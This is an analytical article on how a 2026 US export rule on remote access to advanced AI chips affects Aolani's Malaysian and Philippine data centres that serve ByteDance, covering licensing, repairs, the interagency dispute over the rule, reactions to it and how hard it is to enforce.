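Any of ByteDance's racks that had not left the supplier by 19 November are in the worst position. Aivres needs a licence under the country control to send them to Aolani in Malaysia, and if it knows they are for ByteDance, the data centre control applies as well. Signed contracts and advance payments make no difference. The 30-day allowance covers only shipments already on the way, and Morrison Foerster describes it as conditional.

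The 90-day transition doesn't cover these racks either, because it only lets a data centre continue an existing service. If Aolani had 200 racks running for ByteDance and expected 300 more, it could keep using the 200 until February but would need a licence to receive the other 300.

Giving up ByteDance as the customer would not be enough, because the country control would still apply. Aolani could ask Aivres to deliver to the Philippines instead, which is not one of the five countries. Aivres would then need no licence if Chinese customers could use no more than about four racks' worth of chips at that site and any sites linked to it, but Aolani would have to find a building with enough power. ByteDance could not use its racks there, because the data centre control would apply in the Philippines as it does in Norway.

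The contract terms, which are not public, would determine who bears the loss. If ByteDance paid in advance for racks that never arrive, it may be able to recover the money, or a clause about changes in the law may protect Aolani from having to repay it.

### The 22,000 chips due in early 2027

The Blackwell Ultra chips that Aolani announced in September are due at two sites, which the rule treats differently. Malaysia is due to receive fewer than 12,000 of them, which would cost up to about $800 million at the Journal's price per chip. None of these can now enter the country without a licence, even though Aolani intends them for AI companies, businesses and institutions across South-East Asia rather than for ByteDance.

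The Philippine chips need no country licence unless the Commerce Secretary adds the Philippines to the list. YCO Cloud says the chips are intended for local government bodies, Philippine businesses and startups, and AI companies from around the world. Those AI companies could include a Chinese one, but with B300s the threshold is only about 200 chips, or about 2% of the more than 10,000 planned there.

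If Aolani ran its Malaysia and Philippines sites as one system that moved work between them, BIS could count them as linked data centres. A large ByteDance rental in Johor would then mean that deliveries to the Philippines needed a licence too. Keeping the networks separate would avoid this but would be somewhat less efficient. Aolani would also do well to settle what happens to ByteDance's contract before asking BIS to approve chips for anyone else.

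### Existing leases, repairs and software

| | What is clear | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Existing leases | Signing before 19 November gives no lasting exemption; a service that was already running has until 17 February | What "future export restrictions" would involve, and whether they would fall on the chip owner, the landlord or both |
| Repairs | A replacement chip from abroad is a new delivery of a controlled item | Whether BIS will treat one-for-one replacements more leniently |
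| Software support | Both controls extend to software and technology associated with the chips | Which routine updates and technical help fall in those categories |

When a data centre is leased, it is unclear who must apply for the licence. BIS holds the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" responsible when a data centre changes how it uses its chips. Aolani is the natural applicant because it owns the machines and knows the customer, but a cautious landlord may want to see the licence.

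Repairs would start to matter within weeks. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year that researchers found in older GPUs, a cluster of 36,000 chips would need about 40 replacements during the 90-day transition. Aolani could use spares already in Malaysia. US export rules include an exception for replacement parts from abroad, but BIS restricts such exceptions for advanced chips, so Aolani would need legal advice before relying on it.

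BIS's May 2026 relief for bona fide operators covers servicing chips that are already in place, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. But the relief concerned an earlier question, about chips whose original export might have needed a licence. It is unclear whether an operator that ignored the February deadline would still count as bona fide.

Software is less of an obstacle day to day. ByteDance runs its own programs on the chips, and much ordinary data centre software is outside the controlled categories. But a supplier may now need a licence to send non-public technical information about the chips, or some specialised software, to Malaysia.

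### Washington's dispute over who wrote the rule

BIS normally drafts chip rules and then sends them to other departments for comment. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), contains the remarkable statement that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

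Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on technology and security at the State Department, told *The Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented. According to TechSpot, he thought it showed that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end" until the White House forced it to publish. McGuire was drawing an inference from one sentence in a press release, but the week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed and chip exports for months.

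The dispute matters to Aolani because BIS still has to process the licence applications. If its officials dislike the rule, they might approve more than the Treasury would. But with the White House watching, they might instead approve very few or take a long time.

John Moolenaar, whose committee had called Aolani a conduit for ByteDance, welcomed the rule as "an important step". In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said America's best chips were "simply not for sale" to China, though this was already true of the B200 before November.

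### Reactions from lawyers, Nvidia and China

The law firm Wiley advises data centre operators, exporters and chipmakers to update their compliance procedures. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, is more critical and suggests that companies consider objecting through trade associations or the comment process. It considers BIS's statements about the legality of older deployments contestable. Those statements matter to Aolani and Aivres because a company could face penalties for a past delivery even if it followed the new rule.

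Two days after BIS filed the rule, *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, discussed the consequences for industry and for US-China competition.

Nvidia reportedly halted AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. If the halt covered every customer, it went further than the rule, which still allows American companies to receive chips there with monthly reports. A complete halt may have been a temporary precaution while Nvidia worked out which orders qualified.

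Beijing is not known to have retaliated against the rule. It has been pressing Chinese companies to use domestic chips, so it has less reason than Tencent or Alibaba to defend offshore rental. It would also have to weigh any retaliation against the trade truce, under which BIS had just extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

Neither ByteDance nor Aolani is known to have announced a change of plans by early December, but this is weak evidence that their plans are the same. BIS keeps individual licence applications confidential, so Aolani could have applied on the first day without anyone else finding out, and the transition period still had more than ten weeks to run. The reported halt in shipments is the only development so far that would directly affect Aolani's deliveries, and it would do so whether or not ByteDance was the customer.

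### Objections about enforcement

Bureaucracy Times questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule and how much it will cost companies to comply. The rule is harder to enforce than earlier chip controls because counting racks does not show who is using them, and the customer records belong to foreign companies.

A provider that wanted to hide a Chinese customer could accept a contract from a shell company and ask few questions, describe a training cluster as a recommendation system, or divide one large rental among sites that it claimed were not linked. The customer checks are supposed to catch the shell company. Detecting the other two methods depends on technical facts that only the provider and the customer know.

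BIS has tried to make up for this by threatening governments as well as companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status under US export controls. Foreign companies involved in evasion could end up on the Entity List or temporarily lose access to American goods. Malaysia has more at stake than one data centre, so these threats may persuade it to look at customer records that BIS couldn't get by itself.

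A large cluster is also much harder to hide than five racks rented through a reseller. A neocloud renting out 500 racks has lenders, a landlord, a server maker and a workforce, any of whom might know who the main customer is. The Journal learned of the ByteDance plan from such people before most of the hardware could have been in place.
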